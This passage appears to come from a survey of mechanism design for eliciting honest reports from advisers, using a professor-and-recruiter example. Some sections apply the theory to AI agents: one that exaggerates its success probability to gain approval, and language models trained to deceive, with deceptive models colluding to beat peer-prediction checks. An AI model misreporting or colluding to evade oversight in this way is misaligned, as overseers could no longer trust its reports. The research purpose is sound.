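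Tian proves that a direct mechanism with an agent that is honest and obedient throughout can produce any outcome that an agent's strategic behaviour can produce under some other mechanism. The proof uses the same substitution as before, one period at a time. The new mechanism keeps a simulated record of the messages that an agent of the reported type would have sent, and responds to those. An agent gains nothing by combining a false report today with a hidden action and another false report tomorrow, because it could have done the equivalent under the original mechanism and chose not to.

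The designer has to check honesty and obedience together, because an agent might gain nothing by lying and then following the recommendations, or by reporting honestly and then disobeying, but still gain by lying and then disobeying. The mechanism therefore has to make reporting honestly and obeying at least as good for the agent as telling any lie and then taking whatever action is best for it.

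Tian also distinguishes verification, which limits the claims an agent can make, from monitoring, which produces evidence about what it did. Better monitoring never hurts a designer who is free to ignore the results, but acting on all the evidence, or disclosing all of it, can be a mistake. For example, if an honest report this month leads to a tighter spending limit next month, the agent has a reason to distort this month's report. The designer may do better by promising not to use some of what it learns.

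These theorems assume that agents maximise expected payoffs, and neither paper tests them on real AI systems. The designer has to list every objective the agent might have, which is hard when nobody knows what training has produced. Tian's designer must also commit at the start to a rule for the whole relationship. A company that revises its agents' permissions whenever it learns something new has not made that commitment, so its agents may have the same reason to be vague as the adviser in cheap talk.

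## Payments, refunds and penalties tied to reports

Capping the adviser's choices needs no money, but it can't help with the recommendation letter, because the professor wants every student hired. A payment can help by reducing what the professor gains from recommending a weak student. How much it helps depends largely on whether anyone later learns how good the student was.

### Three payments for the letter

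Suppose the recruiter pays the professor 1 for every student the professor reports as weak. A weak student is then worth 1 to the professor with or without a recommendation, so honest reports are a best response. But two students in three are weak, so the recruiter pays an average of 2/3 per student and gains only 1/3 from honest letters, which is worse than hiring nobody. The payment also has to be exactly 1, because the professor would recommend everyone if it were lower and report even the strong students as weak if it were higher.

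The recruiter can do better if it learns a new employee's ability on the job and can prove it to whoever enforces the contract. Suppose the professor promises a refund of more than 1 for every recommended student who turns out to be weak. False praise now loses the professor more than it gains, so the professor recommends only the strong students and never has to pay. The recruiter doesn't need to trust the professor, because the refund more than covers the loss from a weak hire, and babbling is no longer an equilibrium. (The refund has to exclude students the professor didn't recommend. Otherwise the recruiter would hire students it knew to be weak and claim the money.)

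A professor who could choose the refund would choose a smaller one. With a refund of 1/2 on every weak hire, hiring everybody gives the recruiter 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 0, the same as hiring nobody, so the recruiter is just willing to hire everybody. The professor still gains 1/2 from each weak hire and so recommends every student.

| Payment | Professor's average payoff | Recruiter's average payoff | What the letters reveal |
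|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter pays 1 per "weak" report | 1 | −1/3 | Everything |
| Professor refunds more than 1 per false recommendation | 1/3 | 1/3 | Everything |
| Professor refunds 1/2 per weak hire | 2/3 | 0 | Nothing |

Who designs the payment therefore matters. A sender may offer a guarantee merely as payment for the action it wants. The guarantee makes the advice honest only if the sender would lose more under it than it would gain by lying.

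### Random audits

Checking every hire may be expensive. Suppose the recruiter checks each recommendation with probability p, and the professor pays a fine F if a check uncovers false praise. The professor then gains 1 from false praise and loses p × F on average, so honesty is best when p × F is at least 1. If the recruiter checks one letter in ten, the fine must be at least 10. The biased adviser gains less from lying. With a bias b of 0.1, the adviser gains at most b², or 0.01, from an exaggeration that the receiver believes, so a fine of 0.1 is enough at the same rate of checking.

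A fine works only if the sender can pay it. If the professor has only 4 to lose, the recruiter must check at least one letter in four. *Buying Opinions* (2022) finds a related limit for an adviser who must first gather information that nobody can verify. The client can't buy the information efficiently if the client can never charge the adviser and the adviser's alternatives are poor enough.

Noisy checks also lead to fines for honest senders. If a check gives the wrong answer one time in ten, deterring false praise requires p × F to be at least 1.11. At that minimum, an honest professor loses about 0.11 per strong student to mistaken fines. If p × F is above 10, the professor stops recommending strong students too. Small exaggerations are especially hard to detect when the report is a probability. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) calculates that detecting an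 exaggeration one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many observations.

The receiver doesn't always learn whether a report was true. A recruiter finds out how able its employees are, but not how able the rejected applicants were, so it can't fine a professor who gives a strong student a bad reference in order to keep that student as an assistant. Audits also require the receiver to commit to carrying them out. If the threat of an audit keeps the professor honest, every check confirms the professor's report, and a recruiter who has to pay for the checks is tempted to stop making them.

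### When either side can promise payments

Geffner studies what happens when the players choose the payments themselves. The game runs as follows.

1. Before anyone knows the state, one or both players publicly promise a payment for each combination of state and action. They can promise to pay each other or to burn the money.
2. The sender sees the state and sends a message, and the receiver acts.
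3. Somebody verifies the state and enforces the promises.

The payments don't depend on the message, and there is no limit on their size.

If only the recruiter can make promises, it gains nothing from them. Geffner shows that, with two actions, a receiver should pay to change the sender's advice only in states where the receiver gains more from the change than the sender loses. With a weak student, the gain and the loss are both 1. If only the professor can make promises, the professor can secure 2/3 by paying the recruiter 1/3 for every hire, whatever the student's ability. In general, the sender can secure the joint payoff from the best single action, taken in every state, minus the receiver's payoff under babbling.

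When both players can make promises, the order in which they make them affects the outcome. The table compares outcomes by the players' joint payoff. An outcome is efficient if that payoff is as high as possible.

| Who promises first | Worst equilibrium | Does an efficient equilibrium always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | As good as the best single action taken in every state | No |
| Both at once | Can be worse than any equilibrium without promises | No |
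| Receiver | Can be worse than any equilibrium without promises | Yes |

In the letter game, the professor gets 2/3 and the recruiter gets 0 in every equilibrium where the professor promises first. If the recruiter promises first, they can divide the 2/3 in any way, and in some equilibria part of it is wasted. The recruiter can promise to burn a large sum if it hires a weak student, so that paying it to hire everybody becomes too expensive for the professor.

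Geffner's example shows how simultaneous promises can do harm. Two states, L and R, are equally likely. Action 0 gives both players 4 in state L, but in state R it gives the sender 4 and the receiver nothing. Action 1 gives the receiver 2 in state R and otherwise gives both players nothing. Without promises, the receiver always chooses action 0 and the average joint payoff is 6. But there is also an equilibrium in which the sender promises to burn 5, and the receiver promises to burn 12, if the receiver chooses action 0 in state R. The receiver then chooses action 1 in that state, and the average joint payoff falls to 5. Nobody burns any money, and each player would do worse by changing its own promise alone.

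The sender also has a harder time computing its best promise than the receiver does. With two actions, the receiver can consider each state separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of states. The sender has to choose the states in which to give the receiver good advice, so that its recommendations are worth following overall and it gives up as little as possible. Geffner proves that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

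The sender's problem becomes easy if it can commit to a lottery over payment schemes and privately see the result before it speaks. In the letter game, the professor could arrange a lottery that half the time imposes a fine of more than 1 for a weak hire. The professor then recommends weak students only when there is no fine. As a result, all the strong students and half of the weak ones get recommendations, which is the professor's best rule under Bayesian persuasion.

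Geffner proves that a sender can always get the same best payoff from lotteries over promises to burn money as from commitment to a reporting rule. A random reporting rule is hard to support by reputation, but a court that can verify the state and the result of the lottery could enforce the payments without checking whether the sender followed a rule. However, some of Geffner's results rely on promises to burn very large sums, and it is an open question which of them still hold when payments are limited.

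### Paying an adviser when nobody can verify the state

Often nobody can prove afterwards what the state was, but the receiver may still be able to commit to a payment for each report. Krishna and Morgan study this case, with a receiver who keeps control of the action and can't charge the adviser. In the uniform-quadratic example, the receiver can learn the exact state by paying 2b × (1 − r) for a report of r. This gives the adviser the same incentive as burning 2b × r to back up its claim, but the receiver bears the expense.

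Under this contract, the receiver pays the adviser b on average. With b = 0.12, that is more than the 0.083 the receiver would lose by ignoring the adviser, and much more than the 0.035 it loses under cheap talk. Krishna and Morgan prove that buying full honesty is never the receiver's best choice, in this example or for a wider class of preferences. If the receiver pays for honesty in a high state, the adviser is tempted to claim that payment in lower states, so the receiver has to pay more in all of those states too.

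Under the best contract in the uniform-quadratic example, the receiver pays only for exact reports of low states, and never for more than the lowest quarter of all states. With b = 0.12, the receiver pays for exact reports of states below about 0.19. For higher states it pays nothing, and the adviser says only whether the state is below or above about 0.36. The receiver's average loss, including the payments, is about 0.030, modestly lower than the 0.035 without payments.

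Giving up control works much better at this bias. A cap on the adviser's choices leaves a loss of 0.0121 without payments. If the receiver can commit to both actions and payments, Krishna and Morgan's best contract lowers this only to 0.0118, by paying the adviser in states below 0.12 to accept an action between the two sides' ideals. Payments help most when the bias is moderate. Krishna and Morgan explain that a receiver has little to gain from paying a nearly unbiased adviser, while a very biased one is too expensive to win over. If the receiver keeps control of the action, payments stop being worthwhile once b reaches 1/2.

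### Paying for accurate forecasts

Many advisers report probabilities, and a single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, the forecast may still have been honest. A scoring rule sets a payment based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if forecasters maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report lowers that expected payment.

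The best-known example is the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r of rain and receives

1 − (x − r)²

where x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p loses (r − p)² on average by reporting r instead. With a belief of 0.3, an honest report earns 0.79 on average, while a report of 0.5 earns 0.75. Simpler payments can fail. If the forecaster received r when it rained and 1 − r when it didn't, one who believed 0.3 would do best to report 0.

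Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster cares only about the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The hall's owner gives the forecaster a small kickback if the mayor rents the hall. Suppose the mayor rents it if the forecast is at least 0.5, and the kickback is worth 0.1. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.3 loses 0.04 in expected score by reporting 0.5 but gains 0.1 from the kickback, and so lies. A forecaster with any belief between about 0.18 and 0.5 does the same.

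Boutilier's remedy is to subtract the forecaster's stake from the payment. If the mayor pays the Brier score minus 0.1 whenever she rents the hall, the deduction cancels the kickback, and the forecaster again does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty best has this form, a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision. The payment must also be high enough that the forecaster doesn't prefer to stay silent and hope the mayor rents the hall.

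The mayor has to know the size of the kickback, but a small error does limited damage. If she deducts 0.1 and the kickback is really 0.12, only forecasters with beliefs between about 0.36 and 0.5 will lie. Those lies harm her least, because near her threshold she is almost indifferent between the park and the hall.

#### Moving the threshold instead

Lovén and Tarkoma consider a principal who can't change the payment but can choose which reports to approve. Their main application is an AI agent that needs permission to act and reports its action's probability of success. In their example, the principal wants to approve actions that have at least a 0.4 probability of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent on the scale of the Brier score. If the principal approved every report of 0.4 or more, any agent with a true probability above 0.1 would report at least 0.4.

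Suppose the principal instead requires a report of 0.7. An agent whose true probability is 0.4 loses 0.3², or 0.09, by reporting 0.7, which is what approval is worth. Agents between 0.4 and 0.7 therefore gain by exaggerating, while those below 0.4 don't. The principal approves the right actions even though many of the reports are false. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that when the score is the only payment, any approval rule that sorts the agents perfectly leads some of them to misreport.

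The principal has to know how much the agent values approval compared with its score. If approval is worth more than 0.36, even claiming certainty lowers the expected score too little to deter an agent with poor prospects. The reports also mislead anyone who uses them as probabilities, since every agent with a true probability between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7.

#### When the decision determines what anyone can observe

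A forecaster with no outside stake can still have a reason to mislead if their score depends on which action the principal takes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example where the best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. A forecaster whose prediction of the result is graded by the Brier score will recommend the bad action, because its outcome is easier to predict.

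One solution is for the principal to choose at random, giving every action some chance. Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues show that strict incentives for honest forecasts about every action require this. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes how to pay the expert in this case, by dividing a proper score by the probability of the action taken. If that action had a one-in-twenty chance, the principal multiplies the score by twenty. The expected score then doesn't depend on how likely each action was, so the expert can't raise it by steering the choice. But the principal must sometimes take actions it believes are bad.

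The principal can avoid this by asking only for a recommendation and the expected value of following it. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that payments make honesty the expert's best strategy only if they amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's results. An expert who owns shares gains most by recommending the best action. If the principal offers shares at a range of prices, the expert buys those priced below their expected value, which reveals that value. No such payment can also give the expert a strict incentive to report the probability of a particular outcome.

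Unlike their expert, the professor has another interest in the decision. As with Sreenivas and Larson's linear contracts, no share of the recruiter's payoff below 100% would outweigh that interest.

### When several agents hold private information

Payments can also coordinate several agents who each know something the others don't. The standard method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which makes each agent pay for the loss its presence causes the others.

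Suppose a dispatcher has one client and two taxis, and only the drivers know where they are. Given their true locations, the job is worth 8 to driver A and 5 to driver B.

1. Both drivers report their locations.
2. The dispatcher works out what the job is worth to each and gives it to A.
3. The dispatcher pays each driver what the other one earned, so B receives 8 and A receives nothing. Each driver now has 8, the total value of the job.
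4. The dispatcher charges each driver what the other would have earned without them. A pays 5 and keeps 3, while B pays back the 8.

Step 3 makes the drivers honest. If B pretended to be closer and got the job, B would earn 5 but lose the 8 it would have received from A's earnings. Step 4 recovers the money without weakening this incentive, because neither driver's report affects their own charge.

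Repeating these steps every day can fail because today's report affects where the taxis go, and so affects tomorrow's charges. Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2006), in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, solve this by fixing each agent's charge at the start. In every period, the agents report their current states, the planner carries out the joint action that is best for the group in the long run, and each agent receives the others' rewards minus its fixed charge. The charge is what the planner expects the others to earn per period, starting from a state that everyone knows. Honest reporting is then best for each agent at every point if the others are honest, and the payments cancel out on average.

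Cavallo and colleagues give a two-agent case where the payments and charges don't cancel out in every run. From some point on, agent 1 will earn either 0 or 1 per period, with equal probability, while agent 2 earns 0.4. Agent 2 also receives a payment equal to agent 1's earnings and pays a charge of 0.5, so it ends up with either 0.9 or −0.1 per period, an average of 0.4. If agent 1 turns out to earn nothing, agent 2 would rather leave. The planner has to bind agents to the arrangement, or let them sign up again whenever the system returns to a known state, such as when taxis are back at their depot each morning.

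The guarantee also requires the planner to control the joint action and know how each agent's states and rewards develop. Each agent's reward must depend only on its own state and action. The letter breaks the last condition, because the recruiter's payoff depends on what the professor knows. The payment must use the recruiter's actual results, because a professor paid the recruiter's payoff as calculated from the letter would call every student strong. With actual results, the professor gains 1 and loses 1 on each weak hire, so honesty is a best response, but not a strict one.

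Even then, VCG maximises the agents' total payoff, not the receiver's. The biased adviser and the receiver have the highest total payoff when the action is s + b/2, halfway between what each wants.

#### Learning the prices

A planner who doesn't know the agents' rewards or how the environment changes has to estimate the charges. Lyu, Meng and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022), for a seller who allocates scarce resources among buyers. Each buyer's price is the most that everyone else could earn without that buyer, minus what everyone else earns with the buyer present. The first amount is hard to learn because it depends on a policy the seller never uses. The algorithm therefore first explores, ignoring rewards, to try to learn about all possible policies.

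Exploration takes about T^(2/3) of the T rounds, or 100 rounds in 1,000 and 10,000 in a million. The total shortfall compared with a seller who knew everything from the start grows at the same rate. Lyu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate for the buyers, the seller and the group all at once. The seller can also choose whether its estimates err towards high or low prices, which shifts money between the seller and the buyers.

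Honesty is then only approximately best. A buyer may gain by misreporting its rewards, and an honest buyer may lose by taking part, but the average gain or loss per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. This guarantees little for a buyer who plans to leave after a few rounds.

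## Checking reports against other reports

Fines and refunds work only if somebody eventually learns whether a report was true. A receiver who never finds out can still compare the report with others, from different senders or from the same sender over time. This exposes a lie only if the other reports don't contain the same lie, which depends largely on what the senders want and whether they can coordinate.

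### Two advisers who see the same state

Suppose two advisers both see the state and have an upward bias of 0.1. The receiver asks them at the same time and acts on the lower report. If one adviser is honest, the other can't gain by exaggerating, because the receiver ignores the higher number. But if both add 0.1, each gets its favourite action, so neither wants to change its report.

Even without collusion, small mistakes can undermine honest reporting. If each adviser has a tiny chance of misreading the state, a receiver who hears 0.5 and 0.6 knows that one of them is wrong but not which, and should choose about 0.55. An adviser can then raise the action by exaggerating. Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that when the state is a single number, an equilibrium in which both advisers simply report the state never survives such mistakes,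 whichever way their biases point.

Opposite biases help more if the advisers speak in turn. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) describes an equilibrium for the case where the second adviser has an upward bias of 0.12.

1. The first adviser, who is biased downwards, publicly names a number.
2. The second adviser agrees, or objects by naming a number at least 0.24 higher.
3. The receiver follows the first adviser unless the second objects, and otherwise follows the second.

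Suppose the state is 0.4, so the second adviser wants 0.52. If the first adviser says 0.4, the lowest possible objection is 0.64, which is as far from 0.52 as 0.4 is, so the second adviser agrees. If the first adviser says 0.35, the second can object with 0.59, which is much closer to 0.52 than 0.35 is. The action is then higher than it would have been if the first adviser had been honest.

This reveals the exact state up to 0.76. For higher states, there isn't enough room on the scale for an objection, so the receiver learns only that the state is above 0.76. The receiver's average loss is 0.24³/12, or about 0.001, compared with 0.035 for the best single message from one adviser and 0.012 for the best cap. Even with a bias of 0.4, where one adviser's talk conveys nothing, the loss falls from 0.083 to 0.043.

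The size of the first adviser's bias doesn't matter, but the second adviser's must be below 1/2. If both biases are 1/2 or more, the advisers reveal nothing. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal the state completely. In the simpler scheme, nobody ever objects in equilibrium, so the receiver has no experience to use in judging whether to believe an objection. Mistakes by the advisers could therefore cause problems here too.

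When advisers speak in turn and share a direction of bias, consulting a second one doesn't help. In Krishna and Morgan's example, the biases are 1/40 and 1/9. The receiver loses 0.0083 on average if it consults only the less biased adviser, but 0.0247 in the best equilibrium where both advisers' messages matter. The less biased adviser has to allow for what the other will say, which makes its own messages less precise.

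### Asking each adviser a different question

When advisers report on two numbers, the receiver can often ask each adviser a question that the adviser has no reason to answer falsely. Suppose a manager must set a research budget and a marketing budget. Adviser A would add 0.2 to the research budget and nothing to marketing. Adviser B would add 0.1 to each. The manager asks A for the total and B for the research budget, then subtracts B's answer from A's to get the marketing budget.

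If B is honest, A's report changes only the marketing budget, where A agrees with the manager. If A is honest and B overstates research by t, the research budget rises by t and the marketing budget falls by t. B's loss is then

(t − 0.1)² + (−t − 0.1)² = 0.02 + 2t²

which is lowest when t is zero. So each adviser does best to be honest if the other is.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that such questions almost always exist, however large the biases are. In the quadratic case, they exist whenever the two advisers' biases point along different lines. For each adviser, the receiver finds the direction in which any movement away from the receiver's ideal point would hurt that adviser, and lets the adviser's report move the action only in that direction. No pair of answers is contradictory, so the scheme still works despite small mistakes.

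The 1999 draft also shows that, with quadratic payoffs, the advisers have no other equilibrium between themselves. Both might prefer some pair of lies, but at least one would then want to change its answer. An enforceable side contract between them would remove this protection. The receiver has to know both advisers' biases, but the advisers don't need to know each other's.

The construction can fail when the possible states are limited. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, consider a fixed budget for education, the military and healthcare. The receiver asks an analyst who favours education about the military, and one who favours the military about education. But the two answers may add up to more than the budget, and the receiver must then make a choice that doesn't reward whoever lied. If the biases are large and point in sufficiently different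 directions, no such choice exists. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) cites a more hopeful result by Ambrus and Lu, who found equilibria arbitrarily close to full revelation when senders observe the state imperfectly and the range of states is large enough.

### Two professors and one vacancy

Senders may also know different things. Suppose two professors each recommend one student for the same job, and each learns only their own student's ability. Each student is strong with probability 1/3, independently of the other. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026) study this kind of competition in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*. As in ordinary Bayesian persuasion, the professors publicly commit to reporting rules before they learn their students' abilities.

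Suppose first that the recruiter hires the more promising student, if that student is at least as likely to be strong as weak, and flips a coin to break ties. With honest rules, each professor's student is hired with probability 5/18, or 0.28. But if B is honest, A can do better by recommending all strong students and half of the weak ones. A's student is then hired whenever A recommends them and B's student is weak, which has probability 0.44. Teja and colleagues show that, with a suitably weighted coin, honest rules can be an equilibrium only if both students are strong at least as often as exactly one is.

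The recruiter can remove this temptation by committing to a lottery before the professors choose their rules. It hires A's student with probability

P(only A's is strong) + ½ × P(both are strong)

where both probabilities are the recruiter's beliefs after seeing the letters. It treats B's student in the same way, and otherwise hires nobody. With honest letters, it always hires a strong student if there is one, and earns 5/9 on average, the most it could earn with any rule. If A recommends everybody instead, the belief about A's student stays at 1/3. A's student then gets the job with probability 1/3 when B's is weak and 1/6 when B's is strong, or 5/18 overall, the same as with honesty.

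Teja and colleagues prove that such a rule makes honesty an equilibrium for every prior that gives each combination of states some chance. The rule must never choose a student who is certainly weak, must always choose one who is certainly the only strong one, and must never choose anyone with a probability above the formula's. The recruiter gets its maximum payoff if the rule also always chooses someone when both students are certainly strong. The result extends to more than two senders.

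However, this lottery gives each professor the same chance whatever either of them reports, so honesty is no better for them than babbling. A harsher rule also meets the conditions: hire nobody whenever the letters leave any doubt. Under this rule, A strictly loses by being vague if B is honest. But if both professors babble, neither can remove the doubt about the other's student, so babbling is still an equilibrium.

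The lottery takes away the reason to choose a misleading rule, but something else must still hold the professors to the rules they announce.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Now suppose two professors have taught the same students, and nobody will ever measure the students' true ability. Each professor forms an impression of each student as strong or weak. In 30% of cases both think the student is strong, in 50% both think the student is weak, and in the remaining 20% they disagree.

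If the recruiter pays each professor 1 when their reports match, honest professors earn 0.8 on average. But they could agree to call every student strong and earn 1 without reading any coursework.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced a better method, peer prediction, in 2005. It uses one agent's report to forecast another's and pays according to a proper scoring rule. If the agents share a prior, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium. But *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that uninformative equilibria can pay at least as well. The method also fails if the quantity used to score a report is unrelated to what the agent saw, because a constant report then does at least as well as an honest one.

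### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Later methods use several tasks to measure how often reports would match regardless of the task. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a rule for binary reports that pays a professor 1 if the professor and the colleague give matching reports on the same student, and deducts 1 if the professor's report on one student matches the colleague's report on another.

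Each professor thinks 40% of students are strong, so two honest reports on different students match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. The average payments under the rule are as follows.

| What the professors do | Match on same student | Match on different students | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Both always say "strong" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One honest, one always says "strong" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
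| One honest, one reverses every report | 0.20 | 0.48 | −0.28 |
| Both reverse every report | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

Two professors who call every student strong now earn nothing. This is still an equilibrium, because neither can earn anything by reporting honestly while the other calls everyone strong. But both prefer the honest equilibrium, provided that forming an impression isn't too much work. The rule can't distinguish honest reports from reversed ones, though a recruiter who knows that most students are weak can.

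*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) states the general requirement that agents whose reports are independent of each other must earn zero on average. It adds that few methods create good incentives without assumptions about how the agents' information is related. Three cases show how much the rule depends on its assumptions.

**Collusion.** The professors could agree to say "strong" whenever a student's ID number is even. Their reports on the same student then always match, and their reports on different students match half the time, so each earns 0.5, which is more than they would earn by reporting honestly. The theory excludes such agreements by assuming that each report depends only on that professor's own impression of the student.

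**Shared errors.** If two copies of one model both mistake fluent writing for ability, their impressions always match. With the same 40% of students rated strong, each copy earns 1 − 0.52, or 0.48, while two independent judges earn 0.28. The rule gives senders a reason to report what they saw, but the receiver can't use it to check whether their impressions were accurate.

Suppose a professor has a stake in the hiring decision. The professor sees a weak student, but a report of "strong" would lead to a hire worth 1 to the professor. The colleague also thinks the student is weak with probability 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. An honest report therefore earns 0.83 − 0.6 = 0.23 on average, and a false one earns 0.17 − 0.4 = −0.23. Lying reduces the average payment by only 0.47, so the recruiter has to multiply the payments by at least 2.14 to offset the gain from the hire. It would then pay each professor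 an average of 0.6 per student, although even perfect letters are worth only 1/3 per student to the recruiter. It could recover the money through a fixed entry fee if the professors agreed to pay one.

### When the agents learn how to report

These calculations assume that agents know which rule of behaviour pays best. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, ask whether two learners would learn to be honest by themselves. They show that this isn't guaranteed even if the learners have no regret, meaning that in the long run each does about as well as it would have done with the best fixed option. Under any payment rule based on a fixed number of past rounds, two such learners can collude on a sequence of reports that doesn't depend on what they see.

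They get a positive result for the multi-task rule when each learner's choice depends only on how much every option would have earned so far. The payments for always saying "strong" cancel out because the agreement rewarded in one round is deducted in the next, so the running total for that option stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and reversal add up to zero, so one rises as the other falls. Once both learners favour honesty, each makes it more profitable for the other.

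Feng and colleagues prove that the two learners eventually settle on either both reporting honestly or both reversing their reports. The proof assumes that tasks are independent and have the same odds, and that the learners' signals are binary and agree more often than they differ. As the best-rewarded option's lead grows, the chance of trying any other option must also shrink fast enough. They added this last condition after another researcher found a flaw in the 2022 proof. Their simulations don't test the theorem, because the code drew signals that violated the theorem's assumptions and could count both learners giving the same uninformative report as convergence.

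*Truthful Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2023) adds a peer-prediction reward to reinforcement learning among agents that share the same network weights. This reward scores each message by how well the shared policy, given that message, predicts what another agent does, without checking the message against the true state. The extra rewards sum to zero across agents, so they change each agent's incentives without changing the group's total reward.

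In a simple game, two agents each try to name a hidden bit. Each gets c if both are right, but if only one is right, that agent gets 1 and the other gets −1. When c is below 1, an agent that sees the bit gains 1 − c by misleading one that doesn't. Ohsawa's convergence result requires a weight on the extra reward large enough to outweigh such gains. A designer who doesn't know the payoffs can't be sure of choosing a large enough weight.

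Ohsawa added the reward to IC3Net, an existing network for agents that communicate. In a traffic task with 20 cars, the average total loss fell from 216 to 133. In a hunting task with five predators, it fell from 2.44 to 2.34, less than the variation between runs. Average results improved in all seven tasks, including two in the video game *StarCraft*, but each average came from only three runs. Agents with shared weights automatically satisfy the assumption of a common prior, which separately built agents would not.

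### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to train and evaluate language models without correct answers. Several models answer a question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model that wrote the helpful answer receives

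log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

Its score is therefore high if its answer makes the other model's answer easier to predict.

Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used to compute the scores had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on grades from a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

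In the evaluation experiments, peer prediction detected deception better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak expert relies more on the answer it reads because it can't solve the problem itself, so honest answers help it more and deceptive ones mislead it more. By contrast, models asked to judge answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

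The method was far from reliable on single questions. The honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and model. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Collusion was a problem here too. In tests with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher. A much smaller expert usually still favoured honesty, but the results were mixed with three deceptive models. The models also had no stake in what anyone did with their answers, so the experiments don't show how large the reward must be when a sender wants a particular decision.

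### Limiting how often a sender can say "strong"

A receiver with only one sender can compare that sender's reports with each other. Suppose a professor has 30 students, and the recruiter accepts exactly 10 recommendations and hires everyone recommended. The professor gets 10 hires whichever students they name, so they gain nothing by favouring the weak ones. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that limiting reports in this way works for a wide class of problems. When people face many independent copies of the same decision and their reports must match the known frequencies, the outcome approaches that of complete honesty as the number of copies grows.

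A class of 30 has 10 strong students on average, but the number varies, so a professor who recommends the best 10 will on average include one weak student. The recruiter therefore earns about 8 per class, compared with 10 under complete honesty. With 3,000 students and 1,000 recommendations, only about 1% of those recommended would be weak.

The recruiter never has to find out how good the students were, but it has to know how common strong students are. If only 5 of the 30 are strong, half of the 10 recommendations will go to weak students. The recruiter also has to refuse an eleventh recommendation, even if the professor has 11 strong students. A slight personal preference is enough to distort the professor's choice, as it is when the professor ranks two students.

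If the students come one at a time, a professor who cares much more about this month's hires than next month's will use all 10 recommendations on the first 10 students.

The biased adviser has a stronger reason to be honest under such a rule. Suppose the adviser sees n separate problems at once and ranks them from lowest state to highest. The receiver gives the lowest an action of 1/(n + 1), the next 2/(n + 1), and so on. The adviser's total loss is

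sum of (a − s − b)² = sum of (a − s)² − 2b × sum of (a − s) + nb²

The ranking can't change the sum of the actions, so it affects only the first term, which is the receiver's own loss. The correct ranking minimizes that loss. The receiver's average loss per problem is 1/(6(n + 1)) for any bias. With 10 problems, this is 0.015, less than half of what it loses with the best single message at b = 0.12. The receiver doesn't have to commit to these actions in advance, because they are already its best response to an honest ranking.

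### Telling the truth until a lie pays enough

A recruiter who doesn't know how common strong students are can't set a sensible quota. But they may learn later how well each employee works, and can then judge the professor by how accurate the professor's past letters were. Sobel analysed this kind of reputation in 1985, for a receiver who doesn't know whether the sender shares their interests.

Suppose 60% of professors are always honest and the rest care only about getting their students hired. A professor recommends one student for a job worth 1 to both sides and, later, another for a job worth 2. The recruiter learns how the first student turned out before filling the second job.

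In the last round, a biased professor recommends anyone. A recruiter who still thinks the professor is honest with probability 0.6 calculates that a recommended student is strong with probability

(1/3) / (0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4) = 0.56

This is above one half, so the recruiter hires. A biased professor whose first student is weak could therefore gain 1 by lying, but would lose the second hire, worth 2, when the recruiter found out. So the professor tells the truth about the first student and lies about the second if that student is weak.

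The recruiter learns nothing about the professor's motives from the first honest letter, because both kinds of professor would have written it. The recruiter gets reliable advice in the first round only because the biased professor is saving the lie for later. A biased professor would lie immediately if the first job were the more valuable one, if they gave the second job less than half its full weight, or if they knew that the recruiter would never learn how the first student turned out.

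With no final student, even a professor known to be biased may stay honest. Suppose the recruiter stops hiring this professor's students after one discovered lie. Honest letters bring the professor 1/3 per student on average, so if δ is the weight on the next student relative to this one, a lie doesn't pay as long as

1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 1/3

which requires δ to be at least 0.75. If the recruiter discovers only half of all lies, δ must be at least 0.86. And at δ = 0.9 with every lie discovered, the professor's future hires are together worth 3, so the professor would still lie to fill a single job worth more than that.

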